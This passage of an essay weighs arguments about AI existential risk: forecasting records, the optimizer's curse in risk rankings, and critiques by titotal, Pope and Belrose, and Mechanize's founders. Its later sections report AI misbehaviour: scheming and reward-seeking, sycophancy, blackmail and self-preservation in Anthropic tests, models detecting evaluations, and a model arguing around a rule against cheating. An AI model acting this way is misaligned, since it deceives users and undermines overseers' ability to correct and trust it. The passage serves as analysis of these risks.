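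The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years, with the skeptics giving a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a very large fall in population or widespread misery. "Skeptic" is therefore a rather misleading label for people who thought something terrible was quite likely but a long way off. One skeptic said that policies should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. The small figures for 2100 also reflect a strict definition, which counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years and so left out a prosperous world controlled by AI.

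The best crux both groups agreed on was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. The skeptics tended to wait for demonstrations like this and gave little credit to theoretical arguments with many steps, much as Sempere did. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. Both starting points are defensible, and the project didn't find a way to test one against the other.

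### How well they predicted AI progress

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had done so by more. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

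| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simply predicting no change. Both were too optimistic about physical technology, such as green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Participants' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their estimates of the long-term risks.

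The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey of superforecasters and experts from that April and May. Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040 since the previous summer, superforecasters by about twice as much. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, so the old difference in timelines has disappeared.

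Superforecasters may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. One survey asked for predictions of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and superforecasters predicted it would reach 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

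Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and came to a similar conclusion. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he had a stake in the answer, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow. AI has also quickly become better at making forecasts. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, judged that language models had come close to matching the best human forecasters on social and political questions, a year after writing that they couldn't compete.

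### From fast progress to catastrophe

This record is a good reason to trust superforecasters less about when powerful AI will arrive, and so to raise any estimate of catastrophe that was low because AI seemed far away. The tournament's follow-up survey gives an idea of how much, since assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. Similarly, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

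A correction by a factor of four or five is large, but it closes only a small part of the gap between 0.12% and 20%. The skeptics in the 2023 project already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work this century. Showing that they were wrong about catastrophe would require evidence about such systems' goals, whether people can control them and how quickly they could take over. A gold medal in mathematics isn't evidence about the first two, and it is only indirect evidence about the third. Superforecasters don't seem to link AI's power closely with disaster. In the 2026 survey, after raising their expectations of AI's impact, about 70% of them thought it would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

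The forecasting record somewhat weakens the skeptics' assumption that the world changes slowly. But the same forecasters who underestimated AI's performance on tests overestimated progress with hydrogen and carbon capture, which require physical construction. Several of their reasons for doubting extinction also involved physical obstacles. If AI speeds up work in laboratories and factories as much as it has sped up programming, those reasons will look much weaker.

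The correction could be large for Sempere. In 2023 he gave only about a 40% chance that people would be able to build advanced power-seeking AI by 2070. If all of his 10% depended on such systems and he now assumed they would arrive, he would have to raise it to about 25%. That would match his group's figure for a takeover by 2100 and still be less than a third of the 80% he had objected to.

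## Whether ranking threats inflates the estimate for the worst one

Forecasters disagree so widely about AI partly because they have little evidence to work with. Garfinkel (2022) pointed out in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that this lack of evidence may help explain why AI tops the list of worries, since people who study existential risk tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyze. Climate researchers can use tested models, records of past temperature changes and precise concepts such as sea level. People who study misaligned AI rely on rough analogies, arguments about loosely defined things like "objectives", and guesses about what future developers will want. Ord, who put AI first in his table, also said that the case for it was the most speculative of any major risk in his book.

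This pattern can appear even if everyone reasons well. Suppose several threats each seem at first to have a 10% chance of being a major danger. Research will probably show that most of the threats people can study are not major dangers, as happened with overpopulation, which worried many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s. The threats that nobody knows how to study stay at 10%. Garfinkel compared the situation to choosing between two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of always paying out and a 90% chance of never doing so. You can look up the first machine by its model number, but the second has no markings. You will probably learn that the first never pays out. The second is then the better bet, although it probably never pays out either.

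So it can be reasonable to worry more about AI than about other threats while expecting that worry to look excessive later. How much to worry still depends on the probability you start with. One commenter thought that about 99% of ideas that sound this frightening turn out not to be, and calculated a starting probability of at most 2%. Garfinkel answered that the 10% was only for the few most plausible threats, and that the collapse of honeybee populations, for example, should start below 1%. Another commenter suggested that 50% might be reasonable for a technology more powerful than humans.

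Thorstad draws a different lesson from the same pattern. Asteroids, climate change and nuclear war all looked less likely to cause extinction once people had studied them, so he would lower his estimate for the unstudied threats as well. Suppose you check the first 49 sentences of a fifty-sentence document and find them all correct. That is a reason to trust the last one, unless you already know that one sentence is false, in which case it must be the last. Nobody has independent evidence that something must be very dangerous this century, so Thorstad's inference is fair. But the harmlessness of asteroids is little reason to think AI is harmless, except perhaps as a sign that people who worry about extinction tend to worry too much.

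### The optimizer's curse

Garfinkel's explanation doesn't require anyone to make a mistake, but *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes an effect that comes from errors in estimates. If you estimate the value of several options with some error and choose the one that scores highest, its true value will tend to be lower than your estimate. This happens even if you are no more likely to overestimate any particular option than to underestimate it.

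In June 2026 the pseudonymous blogger titotal applied this idea to lists of existential threats. In titotal's simplest example, threat A has a 0.25% chance of wiping out humanity, but an evaluator puts it at 2%. Threat B has a 1% chance, and the evaluator puts it at 1.1%. A tops the list with an estimate eight times too high. If the evaluator had underestimated A instead, B would have come first. Coming first is therefore some evidence that an estimate is too high, just as winning an auction is some evidence that you bid too much.

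The top option may still be the best choice. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, stresses that the problem is an inflated estimate of what you will get, rather than a bad decision. That changes when some estimates are much less reliable than others, because unreliable estimates have more chances to be wildly high. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal illustrates this with imaginary charities and a correction from Smith and Winkler:

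final estimate = α × raw estimate + (1 − α) × starting guess

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

Suppose the true effects of charities have a spread of 100 lives per million dollars, and your starting guess is that a charity saves nobody. If the errors in your estimates have a spread of 50, then α is 0.8, and a raw estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. If the errors have a spread of 200, α is 0.2, and the same estimate becomes 50. When titotal simulated a mixture of both types without correcting the estimates, a charity with the less reliable type of estimate ranked first 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice.

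The adjustment depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between options. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed a mistake in their simulations and still found that the disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart. The adjustment doesn't depend on ranking, so if you have already adjusted each estimate for its own unreliability, you don't need to adjust the top one again for coming first. Someone who gives a p(doom) without ranking anything may still need to adjust it.

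People who worried about AI already knew this. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) had explained both the problem and the solution 15 years earlier. The new part was titotal's attempt to estimate how large the effect might be for existential risk.

### A hundred imaginary threats

In titotal's simulation, an evaluator examines 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law, a pattern in which large values are rare but not as rare as in a bell curve. Earthquakes, floods and deaths from terrorist attacks roughly follow power laws over some range. No threat in the simulation is less likely than one in ten million, and the chance that a threat's true probability is greater than x is

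10⁻⁷ ÷ x

This is a power law with exponent 2, because the density falls with the square of x. The evaluator then multiplies or divides each true probability by a random error. The errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. Any estimate above 100% becomes 100%.

In one run, the top-ranked threat appeared to have a 6.64% chance of wiping out humanity, but its true chance was 0.00002%. Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was a factor of about 60,000.

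You can get close to this without a computer. The largest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Here each standard deviation is a factor of 100, so the largest error is a factor of about 100^2.5, or 100,000. The true probabilities vary much less than the errors do, so a threat with one of the largest errors usually ranks first.

The size of the effect changes a lot with the settings, but it seldom disappears:

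| Change to the simulation | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 10 threats instead of 100 | about 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats instead of 100 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Errors of one order of magnitude instead of two | roughly 100 times smaller than before |
| Evaluator underestimates every threat by a factor of 1,000, on average | still at least 10 times |

To get rid of the overestimate, titotal had to combine several favorable settings, including few threats, small errors and a strong bias against doom.

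In another version, half the threats were well evidenced, with errors of one order of magnitude, and half were speculative, with errors of two. The true probabilities for both groups came from the same distribution. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-evidenced one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord had rated AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, so titotal suggested that if Ord considered the AI estimate much less certain, he could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater threat. But this follows only if speculative threats are no more dangerous on average than well-evidenced ones, which is much of what people disagree about with AI.

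titotal had reasons for making the errors in the simulation enormous. Forecasters in the persuasion tournament and similar surveys often differed by many orders of magnitude, so some of them must be very wrong. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, also by titotal, describes a man called Ed who knows nothing about the Yellowstone supervolcano. He thinks it would be overconfident to rule out a major eruption in the next 50 years, so he guesses 5%. Scientists put the chance at around 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's guess about 700 times too high. Good data may not help much. Extending the trend from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks gives about a three-in-a-billion chance that an attack will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. If the trend line bends slightly downward, the chance could be a thousand times lower.

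### How much the assumptions decide

The more serious problem is the distribution of true probabilities. Under titotal's formula, each threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being more than 1% likely to wipe out humanity. The chance that any of the 100 threats is that dangerous is about 0.1%, and the worst of them typically has a true probability of around 1 in 70,000. The simulation therefore assumes from the start that almost no threats are very dangerous, so it can't show that a large estimate for AI is wrong.

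Because a probability can't exceed 100%, a threat with a true probability of 10% can't be overestimated more than tenfold, and an overestimate of 50,000 times is possible only if the true probability is below 1 in 50,000. titotal chose the minimum of one in ten million so that the top estimates would look like the ones people publish. But a world with some very dangerous threats and fairly good evaluators could produce a similar list.

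titotal thought that if the argument was wrong, the power law was the most likely reason. The power laws in nature relate small earthquakes to big ones, or small wars to big ones. They don't measure how the danger from earthquakes compares with the danger from war or from a new kind of machine.

The commenter dan.pandori argued that the simulation's settings fully explained its results, because the true probabilities covered only about two orders of magnitude while the errors covered eight. He thought real threats differed by much more than that, and that combining many people's estimates would leave less error. In reply, titotal reran the simulation with an exponent of 1.5, which makes very dangerous threats more common, and with errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude. In one run, the most dangerous threat was seven orders of magnitude more dangerous than the least dangerous one. The median overestimate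 was still more than 100-fold.

This test is much fairer. If the minimum probability stayed the same, the chance that at least one of the 100 threats exceeded 1% was about 27%, compared with 0.1% before. So the curse doesn't depend on excluding large risks. However, titotal reports the median overestimate, while a person's probability of catastrophe should reflect the average danger of threats that look like this one, so dividing estimates of AI risk by 100 would be a mistake. Suppose 99 out of 100 such threats are harmless, and the other has a 50% chance of killing everyone. The median danger is zero, but if you face one of the threats and don't know which, your chance of dying is 0.5%.

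The difference is very large here. Suppose the evaluator puts a threat at 10%, which was Ord's figure for AI. The two sets of assumptions imply roughly these true probabilities:

| Settings | Median true probability | Average true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original simulation | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| Milder settings | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 50 |

With the milder settings, somebody who started at 10% should go down to about 2%. That roughly fivefold cut is substantial, but far less than a factor of 100. The result depends heavily on the settings, since the original ones still give a cut of about 3,000-fold.

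Very small estimates also need some allowance for error. In response to the first version of bgarfinkel's note about speculative risks, a reader quoted a passage explaining that when an analysis finds a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis has a serious flaw may be much larger than that probability. If you were 95% sure of titotal's original settings but would otherwise put the risk at 10%, your overall estimate would be about 0.5%, almost all of it from the possibility that the settings are wrong.

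### Is AI a random draw?

If you run titotal's simulation repeatedly, a different threat usually ranks first each time, but in reality different groups keep naming the same threats, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. In the original post, titotal suggested that this was because an early overestimate had spread through a closely connected community. Yudkowsky's greatest fear in 1999 was a war fought with nanotechnology, which he expected by 2015. He later became convinced that AI was the main threat, and his ideas influenced Bostrom, effective altruists and eventually many other people.

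The commenter Jack_S found this history implausible because it would require Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many researchers in China to have absorbed the same mistaken belief, regardless of the arguments for it. Jack_S thought several people had identified the danger independently, often before anyone ranked threats or gave numbers. He also objected that titotal's imaginary evaluators never learn from new evidence, whereas real researchers have since seen AI systems hack computers and show signs of scheming.

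Jack_S is right that AI isn't a randomly chosen threat, since people can give reasons for expecting machines more capable than humans to be dangerous. But people can agree that AI is dangerous without having independently arrived at 10%. If 25 people made independent errors of two orders of magnitude, averaging their estimates on a logarithmic scale would reduce the typical error to 0.4 orders, and the largest of 100 such errors would be about tenfold. If all 25 had copied the same number, averaging wouldn't reduce the error. Estimates of AI risk fall somewhere between these two cases, because the people who give them read the same books and often know each other.

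Evidence collected after AI became a priority can also help correct an early estimate that was too high by chance, but only if it is relevant to the original question. A successful cyberattack by an AI system shows that the system is capable and perhaps badly behaved, but it doesn't directly measure the chance of extinction. If no experiment can settle the question, titotal doubted that debate would correct a large error.

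### Adjusting estimates and dividing money

The best-supported part of titotal's argument is that raw estimates about very uncertain subjects need to be adjusted. GiveWell, for example, multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming programs, which depend heavily on a single experiment, by 0.13. titotal looked for similar adjustments to estimates of existential risk and found none. Some people have made informal ones, such as the 80,000 Hours employee who lowered their estimate to about 5% because of selection effects. But without a starting guess and an idea of how large the errors are, nobody can tell whether an informal adjustment is too small or whether a further one would count the same doubt twice.

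Someone who thinks AI belongs with the threats that have come to nothing will start with a very low probability and cut the estimate heavily. If they instead think that building a more capable species is dangerous by default, they will start near 50%, and the same formula may then raise an estimate of 10%. The optimizer's curse gives people like Sempere a reason to distrust high numbers from long arguments, but it can't show which starting point is right or provide a replacement number.

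Its consequences for spending are also less definite than titotal suggested. In titotal's view, it makes no sense to put all your effort into one existential risk when people know so little. Several commenters liked the idea of dividing money among causes, but one pointed out that noisy estimates alone don't justify it. If every extra dollar does as much good as the last, the best choice is still to give everything to the cause that looks best after the adjustment. Dividing the money makes more sense if each cause has a limited number of good projects to fund, or if people exaggerate their estimates to win a larger share.

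## Objections from machine learning and physics

titotal's argument about rankings would apply to any poorly understood threat. Three years earlier, in 2023, the same blogger had made a case about AI in particular. titotal works as a computational physicist, and part of that case came from knowing how hard it is to calculate what matter will do. Other critics came from machine learning and wanted anyone who forecast disaster to show signs of it in existing systems.

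### The bullseye framework

In many arguments for doom, building AI is like throwing a dart at random at a board with one tiny safe spot. titotal objected that developers aim the dart, as Garfinkel had with his airplane windows example. titotal added that an AI would have to be able to overpower humanity as well as want to, and that most possible minds, including all eight billion human ones, lack that ability.

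| | Doesn't want to overpower humanity | Wants to overpower humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Can't** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Can** | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A catastrophe requires an AI in the bottom right box.
2. Early advanced AI will have serious flaws, and defeating all of humanity is extremely hard, so almost no early system will be able to do it.
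3. An AI can be safe in this sense without sharing all our values. It only has to not want to kill or enslave everyone, and ordinary development pushes toward that.
4. Some systems that want to take over will try too early and fail, and people will respond with better security and more safety research.
5. So people will probably learn to build AI that doesn't want to take over before anyone builds AI that can.

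The physics supports premise 2. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI designs proteins that somebody mixes in a beaker to produce a microscopic factory. To get this right without experiments, the AI would have to calculate how the molecules behave, and the exact method is to solve the Schrödinger equation. On a grid with 100 points along each axis, describing one electron takes 100³ numbers, or a million. Each further electron multiplies the total by another million, so n electrons take

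(10⁶)ⁿ = 10⁶ⁿ

A full description of the 30 electrons in three water molecules would need about 10¹⁸⁰ numbers, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Physicists use approximations instead. These often work well, but physicists have to test how well they work on something new. titotal therefore expected an AI trying to take over to need a lot of trial and error, which takes time and might give the plan away.

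This is a strong objection to the idea that a factory would work on the first attempt. It matters less if the AI can run a laboratory or pay people to run one, and it barely applies to a takeover through hacking, persuasion or business.

titotal also expected AI to be especially bad at conquest because nobody would build it for that. Developers fix the flaws that affect a system's main job and may leave the rest, much as Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories didn't hurt his chess. But one reader pointed out that companies want AI that can plan, persuade people, break into computers to test their security and run large organizations. Those skills overlap with conquest much more than chess does with politics.

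On premise 3, titotal argued that only a "fanatical maximizer" has a strong reason to conquer the world, unlike an AI that wants to make a reasonable number of paperclips in a reasonable time. A fanatic might rebel to stop its developers from rewriting its goals, but a system with looser goals may not care. Developers would end up with fanatics only if fanaticism scored better during training, and plotting uses effort that a rival system can spend on the task.

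The fourth premise is the weakest. One reader answered that if the first AI doesn't destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. titotal replied that early failures change what happens later. If a rogue AI killed ten million people, governments would regulate and watch AI much more closely, so the next attempt would be harder. And if a thousand equally powerful safe systems are ready to stop each rogue one, making all of them stronger doesn't help the rogue system.

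To illustrate this, titotal imagined that each new AI has a one-in-a-million chance of being friendly and a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to take over. People would see an enormous number of failed takeover attempts before the first success. However, this assumes that each AI's chances are independent. Companies run huge numbers of copies of a few models, and if one copy can take over, the others probably can too. The number of warnings then depends on how many generations of models come before one that can take over, and on whether those earlier models make an attempt. Another reader noted that an AI might rebel early because it expects a stronger rival soon. If the rival is also misaligned, people will have very little time to use the warning.

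### Direct control over training

Quintin Pope, a computer science doctoral student, and Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, were more optimistic about what AI would want. In a late 2023 essay called "AI is easy to control", they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* gives Pope's own estimate of "pure AI doom" as less than 1%. Their argument has three main premises:

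1. Developers can adjust every connection in an AI system, control everything it sees, and copy or reset it to repeat an experiment. Nobody can do this to a person.
2. Parents and societies have much weaker tools, yet most people turn out reasonably well.
3. Each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next.

They concluded that even superhuman AI would probably remain controllable.

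Pope and Belrose called AI systems "white boxes", which started an argument about whether anyone understands them. A critic in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objected that having a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is very different from knowing what goes on inside. Pope replied there that this misunderstood the point. Belrose explained elsewhere that the term meant developers update the system's circuitry directly. Direct updates let developers correct bad behavior they can see, but help less with bad behavior they can't recognize.

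Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, doubted that the argument would apply to AI trained in a substantially different way. He imagined a system that keeps learning after its release, as people do. Developers could test it thoroughly, but after reading the morning newspaper it would differ slightly from the system they had tested. Belrose replied that developers could include this learning in their experiments, interrupt the system, or return it to an earlier state. Byrnes agreed that one newspaper would probably do no harm and said he was thinking of changes over years. He also expected somebody to build a dangerous AI even if a safe method existed, because people often ignore safe methods.

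The most doubtful step is premise 3. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Ryan Greenblatt granted that the process could continue indefinitely if each generation could align the next. But people might fail to give each new generation good goals, and only manage to prevent it from causing a disaster by monitoring it closely. Monitoring could work until AI systems took on tasks too difficult for anyone to check. Sam Marks raised a related problem in the same comments. Suppose trainers press a thumbs-up button whenever an AI makes them happy. The AI might come to care about their happiness or about the button, and either would produce the same behavior during training.

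### Counting goals and counting mistakes

Pope and Belrose next criticized a 2023 report by Carlsmith on "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training so that they can seek power later. Carlsmith argued that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all such goals would give it a reason to behave well in training, whereas an honest system needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, there are more possible schemers than possible honest systems, so other things equal, training would probably produce a schemer.

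Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits, using 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of rules that fit all the examples is

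19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these rules get nearly every other problem wrong, so counting them would lead you to expect a network that had only memorized its examples. The real network also solved new problems. Networks that fail on new problems do exist, and some are close to the ones that succeed. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%.

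This defeats any argument that treats training as a random draw from all the solutions that fit the training data. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but defended a looser version of the counting argument. In his example, Bob eats out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about Bob's tastes, you should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he prefers golf to movies, even though the city has far more movie theaters than golf courses, doesn't tell you much about what he ate. Carlsmith also had arguments for scheming that didn't depend mainly on counting.

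Developers can catch a network that has only memorized its training examples by giving it new sums, but a skilled schemer would pass the equivalent test because it behaves well whenever it thinks it might be being watched. Belrose and Pope answered that "goals" are mostly a way of describing patterns in behavior, so there is no reason to imagine a hidden goal behind good behavior.

Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is as overconfident as Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty. A reader who largely agreed with them about counting thought a likelier danger was that training might reward systems that scheme. Belrose replied that there was no need to address this without a concrete proposal for how it would happen.

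### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, and had by then broken with much of the movement. In Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they took on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Their case can be put like this:

1. A theory about what current training methods produce should make predictions about current systems, and those predictions should be able to fail.
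2. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce alien motives, but the bad behavior they cite looks human, and most AI systems are friendly most of the time.
3. Their comparison of training with evolution is a poor one.
4. AI will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, so developers can find and fix problems as they did with cars and planes.
5. So there is no good reason to think that building superhuman AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

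This conclusion is compatible with a 10% risk. Barnett and colleagues thought the most plausible dangers were those existing systems already show, such as flattering users and "reward hacking", in which an AI scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples was Grok, a chatbot that had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues pointed out that Hitler was human. S.K. replied in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that human motives aren't very reassuring if they include Hitler's, and noted that some chatbots had developed an unexplained obsession with spirals. A reader on the EA Forum added that an AI with ordinary selfish preferences could be dangerous enough.

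On evolution, Barnett and colleagues argued that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, while training adjusts the whole network that produces an AI's behavior. They compared training to a child's upbringing, since someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. Grace had also emphasized how much AI can learn about human values from examples. But another reader of the forum version observed that developers choose only a scoring rule and some data, and a simple formula then determines the individual adjustments. That is more control than evolution had, but much less than setting each connection on purpose.

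The reply to premise 1 is more important. S.K. argued that no existing model could survive on its own or take over, so even a model that would like to has little reason to try. If so, its good behavior says little about what a stronger one would do. Suppose you think it equally likely that future AI will be safe or dangerous. If you are 99% sure that today's models wouldn't plot in the first case and 90% sure that they wouldn't in the second, seeing no plots lowers the chance of danger only to

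0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48%

If you had expected the ancestors of dangerous AI to plot half the time, the probability falls to about 34%. (These numbers are all invented.) Barnett and colleagues can fairly ask Yudkowsky and Soares which figure they would have given in advance. Friendly behavior can't refute someone who expects it equally either way, but that person can't use it to support near-certainty either.

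Barnett and colleagues answered this worry with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody believes that without specific evidence. People can dismiss the possibility because they have a great deal of experience with coworkers who had the chance to poison them, whereas they have no experience with AI systems that had the chance to take over.

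Premise 4 has a similar gap. The essay gives the example of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but too weak to conquer the world. AI will probably spend time in that range too. Developers can learn a lot from such systems, but they will still have to guess whether their fixes will work on the first system that could conquer the world.

Some readers distrusted the essay because its writers profit from faster AI progress. Barnett replied that he had been publishing the same doubts since at least 2023, before he planned a company. The demand for evidence is reasonable whoever makes it, and people on the other side have started trying to meet it. For example, MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* presents the misbehavior of real systems as an early sign that AI is hard to control.

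### Misbehavior in existing models

In July 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported an experiment close to Marks's button example. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded.

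ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. S.K. argued that its training had rewarded flattery, although OpenAI's rules for its models forbid it. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a model's preferences are practically impossible to predict, because you might expect flattery if people reward the answers they like. But the example doesn't help Pope and Belrose much either. OpenAI had all the control over training that they describe and still produced a model that flattered its users, so "you get what you train for" is reassuring only if developers reward what they actually want.

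Two of the other cases are closer to what believers in AI power-seeking had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail and scheming by Claude Opus 4, and a test in which several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. Anthropic invented that test's scenario, so it shows that a model can put its own survival first, but not how often one would. titotal had expected flawed systems to fail in ways that alert people, and these systems did. The failures aren't quite warning shots in titotal's sense, because a model can act to preserve itself without trying to overpower humanity.

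Yudkowsky and Soares also pointed to the strange things models do when given text designed to break their rules. Barnett and colleagues replied that this is weak evidence about future AI because it won't usually face such inputs. That is a fair reply about deliberate attacks, but it doesn't cover Grok. S.K. says an employee of xAI, Grok's developer, had only told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The extreme result of this ordinary instruction fits titotal's prediction that early AI will be full of bugs. It also suggests that developers can't always foresee what a small change will do.

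Barnett and colleagues' best evidence is improvement over time. They say OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without any single solution to alignment, by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing those problems in the next version. This supports their fourth premise for faults people can see. S.K. thought leading models can probably detect when people are testing them, so good behavior in a test may not carry over to a situation the model treats as real. Patching hadn't eliminated even the visible faults by 2026, when an OpenAI model argued its way around a clear instruction not to cheat.

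## How seriously the critiques were engaged

Nearly every critic so far got an answer from somebody. But one blogger answering another is a long way from a funder changing its grants, and "taking criticism seriously" could mean either. Five kinds of engagement leave evidence that an outsider can check:

- People read the critique and praise it.
- Somebody answers it on the merits, addressing its actual premises in writing.
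- An organization funds the critic or invites them to speak.
- Somebody on the other side concedes a specific error.
- Somebody changes a model, an estimate or a decision and gives the critique as a reason.

These don't follow a strict order. An organization can pay a critic for years without answering any of their arguments, as funders do when they commission reviews or run prize contests and then carry on as before.

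Readers' votes on the EA Forum give each post and comment a score called karma. titotal's 2025 critique of the AI 2027 forecast scored 286, and the first comment under it, in which one of the forecasters rejected its main conclusions, scored 92. Readers evidently vote for what they find worth reading, whichever side it takes, so karma is evidence of interest in a critique rather than agreement with it.

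Praise can be just as noncommittal. JWS (2023), a regular Forum user who gives out joke awards each December, honored both titotal and Thorstad that year while sometimes disagreeing with each. Another winner called Thorstad's contributions very valuable "whether or not his views are ultimately correct", which is generous but doesn't commit the speaker to anything. In the 2024 awards, JWS credited Barnett's posts with a major change of mind, toward seeing alignment as a problem of political participation and incentives. This is better evidence of influence, though it concerns one reader and isn't about the likelihood of catastrophe.

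### Grace's hearing

Jenner and Treutlein wrote a long reply to Grace's essay within about two months. Around the new year, van der Merwe and Stafforini summarized the essay in *Future Matters*, their newsletter about longtermism and existential risk, pointed readers to the reply, and interviewed Grace. So the essay reached the people whose case it criticized, along with the best argument against it.

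The interviewers asked Grace good questions. They asked which gap mattered most to her, and she picked the question of how close AI would get to human values. They also asked what to make of so much disagreement over the basics. She tentatively thought it weakened the case for AI risk and reflected poorly on the community, at least compared with an ideal one. She was confused that people who love explicit reasoning had taken so long to write down their central argument carefully, but pleased that Carlsmith had now done it.

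Above all, Grace wanted quantities. AI will add a huge amount of mental labor to the world, and she suggested asking what fraction of it will go toward pursuing goals at all, and what fraction of *that* will go toward goals people would rather avoid. Jenner and Treutlein had mostly argued about the direction of the pressures rather than their strength, so their reply did not answer her request.

This audience probably found it easy to listen to Grace. She told the newsletter that she put the chance of doom at about 7% and was more worried than when she joined the community in 2009. The same issue covered another of her essays, which urged people concerned about AI to consider slowing it down. She half shared the conclusion of the argument she was correcting, and no one had to stop working on AI to accept her corrections.

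### Thorstad, funded and perhaps ignored

Thorstad asked more of the movement, because if he is right about the value of reducing existential risk, much longtermist spending may be hard to justify. He still received plenty of institutional support. The movement funded his Oxford post, and he thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for work on the long-term future, for supporting his paper on power-seeking theorems. He presented his argument about the time of perils at EAGxCambridge and EAGxOxford, smaller conferences related to EA Global, and his doubts about the singularity at EAGxVirtual in 2024. When he posted an update about his blog that December, the person planning the Forum's debate weeks asked him to suggest a topic.

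According to Thorstad, many or most of his blog's readers were effective altruists. He found that they often read his criticisms from beginning to end and were, if anything, put off by the lighter posts.

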